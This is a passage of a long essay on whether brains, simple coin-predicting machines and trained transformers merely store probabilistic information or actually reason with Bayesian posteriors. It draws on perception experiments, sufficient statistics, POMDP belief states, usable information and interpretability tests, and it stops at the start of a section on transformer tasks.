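In 1983 Dennett divided representation into three kinds. Information is *explicit* if the system contains a physical structure that expresses it and has some way to read that structure. It is *implicit* if it follows logically from what is explicit, as the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms. It is *tacit* if it is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly although it stores no statement of the rules of addition.

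In the list machine, the probability of each bias is explicit, the probability that the coin favours heads is implicit, and Bayes' rule is tacit. The counting machine stores 7 and 10, which are compatible with any prior, so Beta(8,4) does not follow from them alone. The uniform prior is tacit in the 1 and the 2 of the formula (h+1)/(n+2). In the device with fixed wiring, both the prior and the rule are tacit, because it stores no symbols from which they could be derived.

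Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the category of tacit representation against writers who think that much intelligent behaviour involves no representation at all. One of their examples is the female cricket, which finds a male by his song. A single mechanism handles the seemingly separate tasks of recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route. It works partly because her hearing tubes transmit only songs of the right frequency. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that she has nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that anything that conveys information about the environment is a representation of some kind.

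That reply makes it very easy for something to count as a representation. If the shape of a breathing tube can represent the frequency of a song, then the learned weight of 0.75 on a signal can represent a prior, even though a different prior with different noise would have produced the same weight. Calling a prior tacit is informative only if something about the system shows which prior it is.

### Why nobody can list a density

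The list of 101 biases leaves out 0.705, and any longer finite list would also leave out values, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1. Rescorla points out that no finite system could store a separate entry for every value of a continuous quantity. Even a statistician's computer cannot do this. If being Bayesian required such a list, no physical system would be Bayesian. A realist can therefore accept that the brain encodes densities implicitly, through parameters, samples or something else that determines them.

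Neurons could work much like the counting machine. In one theory, known as *probabilistic population coding*, the activity of a group of neurons determines a likelihood for each possible stimulus s, such as the tilt of a line. If neuron i fires rᵢ times, then, apart from a constant,

log-likelihood of s = Σ rᵢhᵢ(s), summed over the neurons,

where hᵢ(s) is the logarithm of the neuron's typical response to s. For a coin that has landed heads seven times and tails three times, the log-likelihood of θ is 7 log θ + 3 log(1−θ), which has the same form, with the two counts in place of the firing of two neurons. Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, stresses that this formula relates neural activity to probabilities and is not something that the brain itself calculates.

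Rescorla's point removes the need for a complete list, but it sets no minimum standard for an implicit encoding. A video of the tosses also determines the likelihood of every bias, so realists need some further condition to exclude it.

### Optimal, Bayesian and probabilistic

In 2012, the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma distinguished three properties of decision rules. A rule is *optimal* if it performs as well as sensory noise allows. It is *Bayesian* if it is based on a posterior, even one that comes from a mistaken prior. It is *probabilistic* if it accounts for how uncertain the evidence is on each occasion.

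Two tasks that Ma and William Adler later used show how optimal and probabilistic computation differ. In both, people see a tilted pattern and say which of two categories it came from. In the easier task, one category tends to tilt left and the other right. Suppose that the average tilts are 4° either way, that each category has a standard deviation of 5°, and that both are equally common. If the pattern looks tilted to the right, the best answer is always the right-hand category, however noisy the person's perception is. This rule is optimal but doesn't need to be probabilistic. The right level of confidence, however, depends on the noise. If the pattern looks tilted 5° to the right, the probability that it came from the right-hand category is 0.82 when the visual noise has a standard deviation of 1°, but only 0.58 when it is 10°.

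In the harder task, both categories are centred on the same angle, and one is more spread out than the other. Suppose their standard deviations are 3° and 12°, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The observer should choose the narrow category if the tilt x that she perceives satisfies

x² < [(σ²+9)(σ²+144)/135] × log[(σ²+144)/(σ²+9)].

This puts the boundary at 5.4° when σ is 1°, 8.3° when it is 5° and 12.6° when it is 10°. A perceived tilt of 7° should count as wide in good conditions and narrow in poor ones, so the optimal rule here has to be probabilistic.

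An observer can take account of uncertainty without being explicitly Bayesian. For example, she could put the boundary at 4.5° plus 0.8 times σ, which gives 5.3°, 8.5° and 12.5° when σ is 1°, 5° and 10°. This rule comes close to the best possible performance but involves no likelihoods or posteriors. Ma calls such rules probabilistic but non-Bayesian. An observer who applied Bayes' rule with a bad estimate of the two spreads would be both Bayesian and probabilistic, and could do worse. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) note that strong evidence shows people use prior information and take uncertainty into account, but that this does not imply they carry out the full Bayesian calculation.

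### Strong and weak probabilistic perception

Dobromir Rahnev, Ned Block and colleagues tried to agree on whether taking account of uncertainty amounts to representing a probability distribution, but could not. Their paper, *Is perception probabilistic?*, is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute write together. Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison argue that perception is probabilistic, while Rahnev and Block are sceptical.

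Jehee and Denison say that neural activity represents a distribution if the likelihood or posterior can be expressed as a function of the activity and later stages of processing can use that information when a task requires it. They concede that the definition may need tightening. For example, the retina carries information about the tilt of a line, but extracting it takes complicated processing, and neuroscientists usually reserve the word "represents" for visual cortex, where the information is easier to get at. This emphasis on ease of access is close to Kirsh's idea of explicitness.

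Their strongest evidence comes from recordings of visual cortex. In an experiment published in 2015, Ruben van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they reported the tilt of striped patches, then decoded a distribution over tilts from the activity on each trial. People's reports varied less when the decoded distribution was narrower, even among trials with the same tilt. Edgar Walker and colleagues later recorded from macaques as they sorted tilted patterns into a narrow and a wide category. A model that used the full shape of the decoded likelihood predicted the animals' choices better than one that used only a single best estimate.

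Jehee and Denison acknowledge that most findings of this kind could be explained by two numbers, an estimate and a measure of its spread. Two numbers fully specify a bell curve, so researchers need to find tasks in which later processing depends on distributions with other shapes. Alternatively, perception may use full distributions internally and pass on only a summary.

Rahnev and Block think the dispute is about *strong probabilistic perception*, the claim that the brain itself assigns probabilities that obey the probability axioms to all the states of the world it could perceive. The much weaker claim, *weak probabilistic perception*, is that an experimenter can define a distribution over a limited set of stimuli, and that behaviour depends on more than one summary statistic of that distribution. They argue that all existing evidence supports only the weak claim, which they consider almost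 trivially true.

They illustrate this with an imaginary single-celled organism that has two sensors and approaches whenever the sum of their readings exceeds a threshold. The first sensor detects a molecule from a certain food. The second detects a different molecule, whose concentration happens to go up when the first sensor is more precise. If the threshold is 10 and the first sensor reads 7, the cell approaches when the second reads 4 but not when it reads 2. The cell has no model of possible distances to the food, and the second sensor may have evolved to detect something else. Still, an observer could say that the cell approaches only when it is sure the food is there, because its behaviour depends on both the mean and the variance of a distribution the observer has defined.

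Jehee and Denison's definition does not settle this case. An observer can calculate a distribution from the two readings, but the cell has only one use for it, and it is unclear whether one use is enough to count as using it "when required."

Rahnev and Block also doubt that the strong claim could be true of human perception. People can learn to recognise an unlimited number of new kinds of object, such as mobile phones, so it is unclear which possibilities the brain would assign probabilities to, or how it would add a new one. Rahnev and Block prefer the hypothesis that perception produces a best guess and a measure of uncertainty. For example, someone might see a green apple, with one value for uncertainty about the colour and another for uncertainty about the kind of object.

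For a simple quantity, a best guess with an error bar is hard to distinguish from a stored distribution. A best guess of 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.13 determines Beta(8,4), given that the distribution belongs to the Beta family. The numbers 8 and 4 are not themselves probabilities, but the distribution they specify obeys the axioms of probability. Rahnev and Block accept that a brain might represent a distribution by its mean and higher moments. The same mean and standard deviation could then count as a distribution in one system and as a guess with an error bar in another, depending on how each system uses them.

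### Where would the probability be?

Block objects more generally to evidence like van Bergen's on the grounds that being sensitive to something is not the same as representing it, which he illustrates with the pea plants. Gross points out that this objection would apply even if researchers found an internal state in a plant that varied with the variability of its nutrients, because it would still be controversial to say that the state represented that variability.

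He considers two replies. One uses a criterion that the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed in 2018 as sufficient for representation. By this criterion, a state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this helps explain the system's success. To carry information, the state must make the condition more or less probable, and the correlation must hold for a systematic reason across a range of states, as when different states go with different colours. The information must also help explain why the system performs its task reliably, or how it came to perform it through evolution, learning or its own survival. This explanation must not depend on a more basic correlation. For instance, a state in a frog's brain correlates with patterns of light as well as with flies, but the correlation with flies explains why the frog gets fed.

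Gross thinks the states that van Bergen and colleagues decoded could plausibly meet this condition, once the condition is extended to cover probability distributions. The condition also excludes the video of the coin tosses. The video's frames correlate with the posterior as well as the counts do, but that correlation does not explain any success of the camera.

His other reply is that the probability may not be part of what the state represents. Someone can believe that there is a 0.7 probability that it is cold, or she can have a credence of 0.7 that it is cold. The probability is in the *content* of the first belief, but in the second case it is in the *attitude*, her degree of confidence in a proposition that doesn't mention probability. Young children may have degrees of confidence long before they have any concept of probability. If perception is like this, a system that represents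 the tilt of a line needs only to treat different tilts as more or less credible. It still has to represent tilts, but it doesn't have to represent probabilities, so Block's objection does not apply.

Gross does not choose between the attitude view and the content view. The attitude view requires less of the system, but evolution might have equipped perception to represent probabilities without learning. The content view would have an advantage if a single perceptual state could assign one probability to an object's colour and another to its shape, since one attitude could not easily do both. He knows of no clear case in which a model of perception requires such a state.

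### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

Xue and Rahnev avoid these questions by asking only whether a model's algorithm explicitly applies Bayes' rule. If it does, they call the model explicit-Bayes, even when its prior or its assumed rewards are wrong. They don't ask whether a model represents uncertainty or is in some sense rational, because many models that don't use Bayes' rule would also qualify.

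The criterion excludes some models whose designers consider them Bayesian, including a group that relies on sampling. In the coin example, the device with a thousand samples never calculates the probability of any bias. It discards samples at random, and the remaining samples are distributed like the posterior. Gross makes the related point that many approximations move between states with particular probabilities but have no states that represent probabilities.

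Another group uses *amortised inference*, in which a network learns in advance to turn data directly into an answer. The computation done in training is spread over all later uses. A network could learn to output 8 and 4 when given a record of seven heads in ten tosses. Even if the training examples were computed with Bayes' rule, the network does not apply the rule when it answers.

Xue and Rahnev accept that such models are still Bayesian at Marr's computational level. They say the same of "fast and frugal" heuristics, which use only the most informative clue. Other researchers have shown that these heuristics match Bayesian inference with extreme priors, but their algorithms apply no such priors.

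### How confident do people feel?

The most direct tests are of the *Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, which holds that people's confidence in a decision reflects the posterior probability that it is correct. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) tested this hypothesis with the two tilt tasks. Eleven people learned the categories from clear patterns with feedback. They then judged patterns at six levels of clarity without feedback, reporting the category and one of four confidence levels with a single button press.

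Adler and Ma scored each model by how well it predicted trials it had not been fitted to, on a logarithmic scale where a difference of more than 5 counts as very strong evidence. Summed over the eleven people, a Bayesian model beat a model that ignored how uncertain the evidence was by 2,265 points. But two simple rules beat an improved version of the Bayesian model by 1,398 and 1,167 points. These rules set the boundaries between responses by a linear or a quadratic function of the noise, much like the rule of 4.5° plus 0.8σ.

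A Bayesian observer might do badly because she has learned the categories badly, so Adler and Ma also tested a Bayesian model in which the observer has mistaken beliefs about how spread out the categories are. In a version of the analysis with fewer assumptions about the noise, this reduced the quadratic rule's lead from 1,676 points to 768, which is still large. The results count against explicit use of Bayes' rule in these tasks, but they also show that people take account of their uncertainty from one trial to the next.

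The studies that Xue and Rahnev cite against the hypothesis compare it with the view that confidence follows the strength of the evidence. The two can make very different predictions when people know how hard a trial is. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and an average strength of 2 on easy trials and 0.5 on hard ones. When people make mistakes, the misleading evidence has an average strength of 0.37 on easy trials and 0.64 on hard ones. If confidence follows strength, people should be less confident in their mistakes on easy trials. A Bayesian gives the same evidence more weight when she knows that a trial is easy. At those average strengths, she should give her wrong answer a probability of 0.82 on an easy trial and 0.65 on a hard one. In 2024 Xue, Medha Shekhar and Rahnev gave people information about difficulty in three experiments, and reported that people's confidence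 behaved as the evidence-strength view predicts.

In a 2022 study by Shannon Locke, Michael Landy and Pascal Mamassian, people judged whether a cloud of dots was centred to the left or right, and after every two decisions they said which one they were more confident about. For most people, the best-fitting rule used either visible features of the cloud or its distance from the centre divided by the uncertainty. The second rule is not clearly non-Bayesian, because if every position is equally probable beforehand, it ranks decisions in the same order as their probability of being correct. For example, a cloud that seems to be 2 units to the right with an uncertainty of 1 has a 0.98 probability of being on the right, and so does one that seems to be 4 units to the right with an uncertainty of 2.

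In a 2020 experiment, Hsin-Hung Li and Ma used three categories instead of two and found that the gap between the two highest posterior probabilities explained confidence better than the highest probability alone. For example, posteriors of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would leave people less confident than posteriors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This contradicts the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, but a system has to work out the posterior probabilities before it can compare them. Xue and Rahnev treat the Bayesian confidence hypothesis as the explicit-Bayes hypothesis applied to confidence. Li and Ma's result suggests that people could violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis and still satisfy the explicit-Bayes hypothesis.

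### Is the criterion too narrow?

The device that stores samples shows that the distinction can be hard to draw. When it discards samples after a head, the share of remaining samples near any bias equals the earlier share near that bias, multiplied by the probability of a head at that bias and divided by the fraction of all samples that remain. This is Bayes' rule, with shares of samples in place of probabilities. One could say that the device applies the rule to its samples, or that it only keeps or discards each one. The criterion is clear for models written as equations, but less clear for physical systems, because nothing specifies which of their operations count as applying a rule.

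Xue and Rahnev's experiments can also rule out particular explicit-Bayes models more easily than they can confirm one. If an explicit-Bayes model predicts people's choices better than a threshold rule, an amortised network with the same outputs would predict them equally well. Varying the conditions, as Xue and Rahnev recommend, helps distinguish the network from the explicit-Bayes model only if the network would fail in some conditions, and a network trained on a wide enough range might not fail in any.

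In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) observe that almost any computation is Bayesian for some choice of model. For instance, averaging ten measurements of a car's speed gives the most probable speed if the errors follow a bell curve and all speeds are equally probable beforehand. They conclude that inspecting every step of a single calculation will not settle whether it is probabilistic, because the same steps can be described with or without probabilities.

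They propose two conditions that concern use. First, a representation must encode uncertainty whatever its source. Someone who has learned only to distrust her speed estimates in the dark, for example, represents darkness rather than uncertainty, and will not become more cautious in fog. They raise the same doubt about Walker's macaques, whose neurons might have encoded the pattern's perceived contrast. Second, the representation must make new tasks easier to learn than a non-probabilistic representation would.

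The two approaches classify some systems differently. Suppose a sealed program applies Bayes' rule to every pattern it sees but outputs only the most probable category. It is explicit-Bayes by Xue and Rahnev's criterion, but nothing outside the program could use its posterior to learn a new task. The network that outputs 8 and 4 fails their criterion. It could still meet both of Lippl and colleagues' conditions without ever applying Bayes' rule, if another part of the system can use those two numbers to set the odds for a new bet on the coin, and if they reflect uncertainty from every source that affects it.

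## What separates storing a sufficient statistic from reasoning with it?

A network that turns seven heads in ten tosses into the numbers 8 and 4 has kept everything the tosses reveal about the coin's bias, so those numbers are a *sufficient statistic*. A clerk could store the same information by writing "8, 4" on a slip of paper, without using it to infer anything. Finding a sufficient statistic inside a brain or a program therefore doesn't show that anything there makes inferences with it.

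### Fisher's factorisation

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of sufficiency in 1920. Let D be the data and T(D) a summary of them. The summary is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if the probability of the data splits into two factors,

P(D|θ) = g(T(D), θ) × k(D),

where k does not involve θ, and g depends on the data only through the summary. Suppose a record lists the results of ten tosses and the time of each. Then g is θ⁷(1−θ)³, which depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, and k is the probability of those times, which has nothing to do with the bias. In Bayes' rule, k multiplies the probability of every bias by the same amount and cancels out. Someone who has only the two counts therefore reaches the same posterior as someone who has the whole record, whatever prior they share.

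The whole record is also sufficient, because the factorisation holds for any data and any unknown quantity when T(D) is D itself, g is the likelihood and k is 1. A video of the tosses is therefore sufficient, as is the table machine's list of results. Sufficiency can't be enough for inference, because then every recording device would be making inferences about everything it recorded.

A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic. Such a summary discards whatever is irrelevant to θ. Two records share a minimal summary exactly when the ratio of their likelihoods is the same for every θ. Any two orderings of seven heads and three tails have a ratio of 1, so a minimal summary leaves out the order. One head in one toss and seven heads in ten have the ratio θ/(θ⁷(1−θ)³), which varies with θ, so a minimal summary distinguishes them even though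 both give a prediction of 2/3.

Which sufficient statistic is minimal depends on the hypotheses. If the bias can only be 0.75 or 0.25, the difference machine's count of heads minus tails is enough. If heads tend to follow heads, even the separate counts of heads and tails are not enough. Checking for that pattern requires the order of the flips, which the clerk has on the tape but someone who kept only the counts has lost.

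Storing a minimal statistic still doesn't amount to inference, since a clerk who tallies heads and tosses can do that. The list machine's probabilities are also minimal, because given the uniform prior, one can calculate them from the counts and the counts from them. The list machine and the counting machine therefore hold the same information about the coin, and they must differ in what they can do with it.

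### Belief states

The coin's bias stays the same, but many unknown things change, sometimes because of what one does. Suppose the coin factory has a press that is either good or worn, and a good press has a 0.1 probability of wearing out each hour. A foreman checks one coin an hour, which has a 0.1 probability of being flawed if the press is good and 0.5 if it is worn. He can't see the wear, and after each check he must decide whether to replace the press. This is a POMDP, the kind of decision problem Biehl and Virgo used in their test.

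If his credence that the press is worn is 0.2, then an hour later, before he checks a coin, it should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A flawed coin then raises it to 0.66, and a sound one lowers it to 0.18. Counting flaws is not enough here, because the order of the results matters. Starting from 0.2, a flawed coin and then a sound one bring his credence to 0.56, while a sound coin and then a flawed one bring it to 0.64.

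His credence is a belief state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general update. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s is

b′(s) = P(o|s,a) × Σ P(s|a,r) b(r) / P(o|b,a), summed over the old states r.

The sum carries the old belief forward through any change in the hidden state, and the rest of the update is Bayes' rule. In the standard model, a decision-maker who knows only the belief state b can choose actions as well as one who remembers every action and observation. Hauskrecht calls the complete history "a trivial case" of a state that summarises the available information. The belief state is more convenient because it does not grow with time.

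This kind of sufficiency depends on the model and on the decision-maker's goals. Hauskrecht notes that belief states are not enough when observations or actions are delayed. If a new press takes three hours to arrive, the foreman also has to remember whether he has ordered one. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) attributes this sufficiency to expected reward being a weighted average over hidden states, and notes that someone who cares about risk may need more information. For example, if the factory goes bankrupt once its losses reach a certain limit, the foreman needs to know how much it has already lost.

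A system can also act optimally without a distribution over hidden states. *Informed POMDP* (2023) relies on an earlier theorem that gives two conditions under which a summary of the history is enough for optimal control. The first is that the system can update the summary from its last value, the latest action and the latest observation. The second is that the system can predict the next reward and observation as well from the summary as from the full history. A foreman who had never heard of wear could track the probability that the next coin is flawed. When the first foreman's credence in wear before the check is 0.28, this probability is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.212. If the factory's income depends only on flaws and the cost of new presses, the second foreman could do just as well as the first with this number.

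### Information that a reader can use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four questions about an internal state. Does it carry information about something? Is the information relevant to the system's goals? Is it in a format the system could use? And does the system use it? A state can meet the first three conditions and still have no effect on anything.

The difference between carrying information and carrying it in a usable format has a precise measure. In Claude Shannon's theory, the information that X carries about Y is the amount by which X reduces the lowest possible log loss in predicting Y. This assumes a predictor with unlimited powers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the predictor to a chosen family V, which must include the option of ignoring X. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest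 expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. The *predictive V-information* is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's measure.

Suppose a tape holds ten tosses of a coin from a factory that makes every bias equally often, and a reader has to predict the eleventh. Without the tape, the best prediction is heads with probability 1/2, which has an expected loss of 1 bit. A reader who can see only the last toss should predict heads with probability 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, which lowers the expected loss to 0.918 bits. A reader who can count all the heads can lower it to 0.777 bits. The same tape therefore provides 0.082 bits of usable information to the first reader and 0.223 bits to the second.

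Processing data can never increase its Shannon information about something, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which in principle reveal his plans but are of no use until someone decrypts them. Similarly, suppose a device works out whether a coin favours heads, then stores the answer as two digits. The first is random, and the second matches it if the answer is no and differs if the answer is yes. The digits determine the answer, so they carry one full bit. But a predictor that can only take a weighted sum of the digits and convert it to a probability can do no better than predicting 1/2 every time, so the digits carry no usable information for predictors of that kind. If another part of the device compares the digits and records "same" or "different", those predictors can use the whole bit.

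Whether information is usable depends on the system reading it. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving a person's retina could count as representing objects for her own visual system, which can decode them, much as an encrypted file represents its contents for someone with the key. Researchers looking for information in a brain or a network usually fit their own simple readout, often a weighted sum. If the readout succeeds, the information is decodable, but the system itself may have no part that reads it that way.

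Conversely, a model can retain information that its choices don't show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that scores each possible answer and chooses the highest-scoring one. It always chooses the same answer, but the correct answer can be read exactly from the runner-up's score. For example, option A might always score 5, while option B scores 2 when B is right and 1 when it is wrong. An observer who sees only the choices would conclude that the model has lost the information.

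### Wu's two systems

Even a perfect report of a posterior does not show that a system uses the posterior for anything else. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, proves this with a task that resembles predicting whether a lamp will light when its switch may be upside down. Let θ be 0 if the switch works normally and 1 if it works in reverse, with equal chances. Seeing the switch's position and the lamp's state once reveals θ.

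Two systems, A and B, both store p, the probability that the switch is reversed, and report it when asked. It starts at 1/2 and moves to 0 or 1 after one observation, as Bayes' rule requires. Both systems then have to predict the lamp from a new position of the switch. A reverses its prediction if p is 1, while B always predicts as if the switch were normal. A is therefore always right, and B is wrong whenever the switch is reversed, which is half the time.

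Wu also calculates the usable information. Since the two systems store the same p, any family of predictors that can read it gets the same one bit from both. Usable information measures what a predictor could do if it used the state well, which B's classifier doesn't.

Wu grants that B may be an implausible model of a competent reasoner, but argues that ruling it out requires an assumption about how the posterior is used, which is the point in question. This argument counts against anyone who shows that a system reports the right posterior and then assumes the decision rule. It doesn't count against a Bayesian model that specifies the actions, the losses and a decision rule, which does rule out B.

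However, B does use p, because its reports depend on it. The posterior affects one kind of behaviour but not another, so whether the system uses its posterior depends on which behaviour we mean.

### New questions for the coin machines

The list machine and the counting machine were each built to display the probability of one more head. Suppose someone asks, after seven heads in ten tosses, for the probability that the next two tosses both land heads. Squaring the displayed prediction gives (2/3)², or 0.44. The correct answer is 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.46, because a head on the first toss would raise the prediction for the second. The difference of 0.017 is the variance of the posterior, Beta(8,4), so squaring the prediction treats the bias as known to be exactly 2/3.

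She might also ask how probable it is that the coin favours heads. The probability is 0.89. Or, if an inspector reports that the coin's bias is at most 0.7, she might ask for the new probability of heads on the next toss. Cutting off the posterior at 0.7 and rescaling it gives 0.58.

| Machine | Two heads in a row | Coin favours heads | Next toss, if the bias is at most 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Square each bias, multiply by its probability and add up | Add up the entries above 0.5 | Delete the entries above 0.7, rescale and predict as usual |
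| Counting | Read the display, enter an imaginary head, read it again and multiply | Add a formula for Beta distributions | Add the same formula, cut off at 0.7 |
| Correcting | As for the counting machine | Recover the 8 from p and n, then add the formula | Recover the 8, then add the formula |
| Table | Look up two rows and multiply | Print another column, or add a program that counts heads and applies the formula | Print another column, or add the program |

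The list machine needs new instructions for each question, but they use steps it already performs. The other three need an engineer to supply both the extra mathematics and a prior. With a Beta(5,5) prior, which favours fair coins, a machine would display 2/3 and give a probability of 0.82 that the coin favours heads, but the two answers would come from different posteriors.

A device that stores only its latest prediction loses information that no added machinery can recover. For example, a stored 2/3 could have come from one head in one toss or from seven heads in ten. Wu proves this in general for two equally common histories that leave a system in the same state. If a question has a different correct answer after each history, and the system has nothing else to go on, any procedure for answering it is wrong at least half the time.

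### Is rolling the predictor forward reasoning?

One can answer all three questions without a formula or a list by using predictive resampling, which feeds a machine simulated tosses drawn from its own predictions. To account for the inspector's report, one can discard every run whose final share of heads is above 0.7. About 57 per cent of the runs remain, and 58 per cent of those begin with a head.

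The answers are as good as the list machine's, but they take more computation. Getting within about two percentage points of 0.89 takes a million predictions, from a thousand runs of a thousand tosses, while the list machine only has to add up fifty of its 101 entries. The method can also only answer questions about how the coin will land, so it couldn't settle the disagreement between the two observers of the drifting coin, who agreed about every future toss.

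If an experimenter runs the simulation, she does the reasoning and the machine is her instrument, like a navigator's chart. It is harder to deny that the system reasons if it contains the loop itself, starts it when a question comes up, and acts on the result. Predicting only one toss at a time need not count against it, since the list machine only multiplies and adds, and nobody expects each step of a calculation to be an inference by itself.

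The loop needs one more feature, a way to keep imaginary tosses apart from real ones. If the counting machine entered two imaginary heads and could not remove them, its counts would become 9 and 12 and its display would rise to 0.71, although nobody had tossed the coin. Wu makes the related point that a scientist can calculate accurately within a model she believes is false.

### Marks of reasoning

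These cases suggest some signs that a system reasons with a posterior. None is decisive, because each also appears in some system we would want to exclude.

A reasoning system should update its own state from new evidence. Wu describes another pair of systems that make the same predictions about the lamp when an experimenter writes the correct setting into their memory. When they have to learn the setting from an example, one sets its memory correctly and the other leaves its memory unchanged. A test in which the experimenter supplies the state can't distinguish them. But a tape recorder also updates its own state, by adding each new toss to the end of the tape, so this requirement excludes very little.

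The same state should also serve for many questions and many loss functions. For Beta(8,4), the best estimate of the bias is 0.667 under squared error, 0.676 under absolute error, and 0.70 if only a near-exact estimate earns a reward. A system that has stored only 0.667 has the best estimate for only the first of these. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a similar requirement for language models, that a representation of belief should work uniformly across subjects. It also requires coherence, but notes that many structures will approximately satisfy the laws of probability, so coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief.

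The state should also combine correctly with information from elsewhere. Suppose two counting machines watch different tosses of the same coin. One has seen one head in one toss, the other seven heads in ten, and both display 2/3. Averaging the displays still gives 2/3, but the correct prediction from all eleven tosses is 9/13, or 0.69. Adding the counts gives the correct answer, as does multiplying two lists of posterior probabilities entry by entry and rescaling. The Bayesian transfer test checks for the same ability when a familiar prior meets a new likelihood or loss.

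If a system reasons with a stored state, changing that state should change its behaviour in a predictable way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or altering the information in a state and checking whether later computations change as expected. A change alone is not enough, since cutting the power would also change a machine's display. If someone turns the counting machine's 7 into an 8, the posterior becomes Beta(9,3), so the display should rise to 0.75, and any machinery for the other questions should now give 0.58 for two heads in a row and 0.97 for a coin that favours heads. In Wu's system B, changing p would alter the reports but not the predictions about the lamp.

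In trained networks too, decoding a state and altering it can lead to different conclusions about what the network uses. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, decoded a Bayesian belief state from the first layers of a language model, but replacing the contents of those layers did not steer its predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse case, in which states controlled a network's answers although a readout recovered little from them. Behavior alone can sometimes show what a system uses. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs attacked cardboard shapes that moved like worms, which suggests that the frogs rely only on features that the cardboard and the worms share.

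Finally, a mistake in the state should affect later answers in predictable ways. Suppose a faulty sensor records one of the three tails as a head. The counting machine will display 0.75 instead of 0.67, and the error will fade slowly. If the next ninety tosses include sixty heads, the display will be 0.676 instead of 0.667. Now suppose the sensor works but the table machine has a misprint, so the row for this record contains 0.75. The machine gives one wrong answer, and the next toss takes it to another row, where the answer is correct. The pattern of errors is therefore evidence of whether successive answers depend on one evolving state or on separate entries. It is not conclusive, because a toss entered wrongly in the table machine's record will also affect every later answer.

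Philosophers disagree about whether error belongs on such a list. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion, along with information and use. In its example, part of a network misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the network gives the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion that Harding proposed in 2023 and rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That is a reasonable objection to making error part of a definition, but an experimenter can still use errors as evidence, because they show which answers depend on the same state.

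She also has to distinguish a wrong state from a good state that the system uses wrongly. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on glasses that shift or flip the image. The person's visual system keeps most of the information about where things are, but they reach to the wrong side of a cup. System B has the same kind of fault. Its p is correct, and correcting its evidence further would not help it predict the lamp.

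A table machine with enough rows and extra columns would do well on nearly all of these tests. It updates its record, answers many questions, gives the right answer for a record that combines two others, and responds correctly if someone alters a recorded toss. Only an error in the table would reveal that it was looking up answers. The tests can rule out a video or system B, but as Block argued about conversation, passing a list of tests doesn't guarantee the right kind of processing.

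### A matter of degree?

A deflationary critic would reply that no line separates the two. An engineer could start with the table machine and add, in turn, a program that counts heads, a formula for Beta distributions, a cut-off for the inspector's reports and a loop for imaginary tosses. At no step would the machine suddenly begin to reason. Some of the literature points the same way. Baker and colleagues say that the boundary between a state the system could use and one it does use is sometimes fuzzy and may be a matter of perspective. They do not aim for a single definition of representation, and think that looser and stricter notions suit different research projects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes coherence and uniformity as matters of degree.

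The critic is right about the sequence of machines, but that doesn't make its two ends alike. A list machine can answer a question about a two-headed run, a bet or an inspector's report with a few more additions and multiplications, while a video needs somebody to watch it, count the heads and do the mathematics. One could rank systems by how much has to be added before they can answer a given set of questions. The ranking would depend on the choice of questions and on which operations count as simple, so two researchers could rank the same systems differently without either being wrong.

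Some of the differences are all or nothing. A system that stores only 2/3 has lost the information about whether that number came from one toss or ten, and no added part can restore it. Whether changing a particular state changes a particular behaviour also has a definite answer. Changing System B's posterior changes its reports but not its predictions about the lamp.

The word "reasoning" is vague because it covers many such findings. For someone who wants to predict what a system will do with a new prior or a new bet, the separate findings are more useful than the word, and the lack of a sharp boundary between storing and reasoning matters little. It matters more to a realist who holds that a system either does or does not compute with a posterior. She can specify which questions and losses she has in mind. The counting machine then computes with its posterior to predict the next toss,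 but not to judge whether the coin favours heads, unless someone adds the formula for that.

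## What have tests on trained transformers shown?

An experimenter can read every number inside a trained neural network, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a human brain. Most recent experiments of this kind use *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words, parts of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. At each position in the sequence it holds a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each of the network's layers in turn adds to the numbers in this list. One part of a layer, called *attention*, copies information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the list into its prediction.

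Training sets a transformer's *weights*, which determine what each layer does and stay fixed afterwards. A trained transformer therefore resembles the device with fixed wiring, which turned a whole record of tosses into a prediction of 2/3. Comparing the transformer's outputs with Bayes' rule can show only that it is as-if Bayesian. To show that a posterior is decodable, researchers have to recover it from the residual stream. To show that the network also uses it, they have to change it and check that the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

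### Tasks with a known posterior

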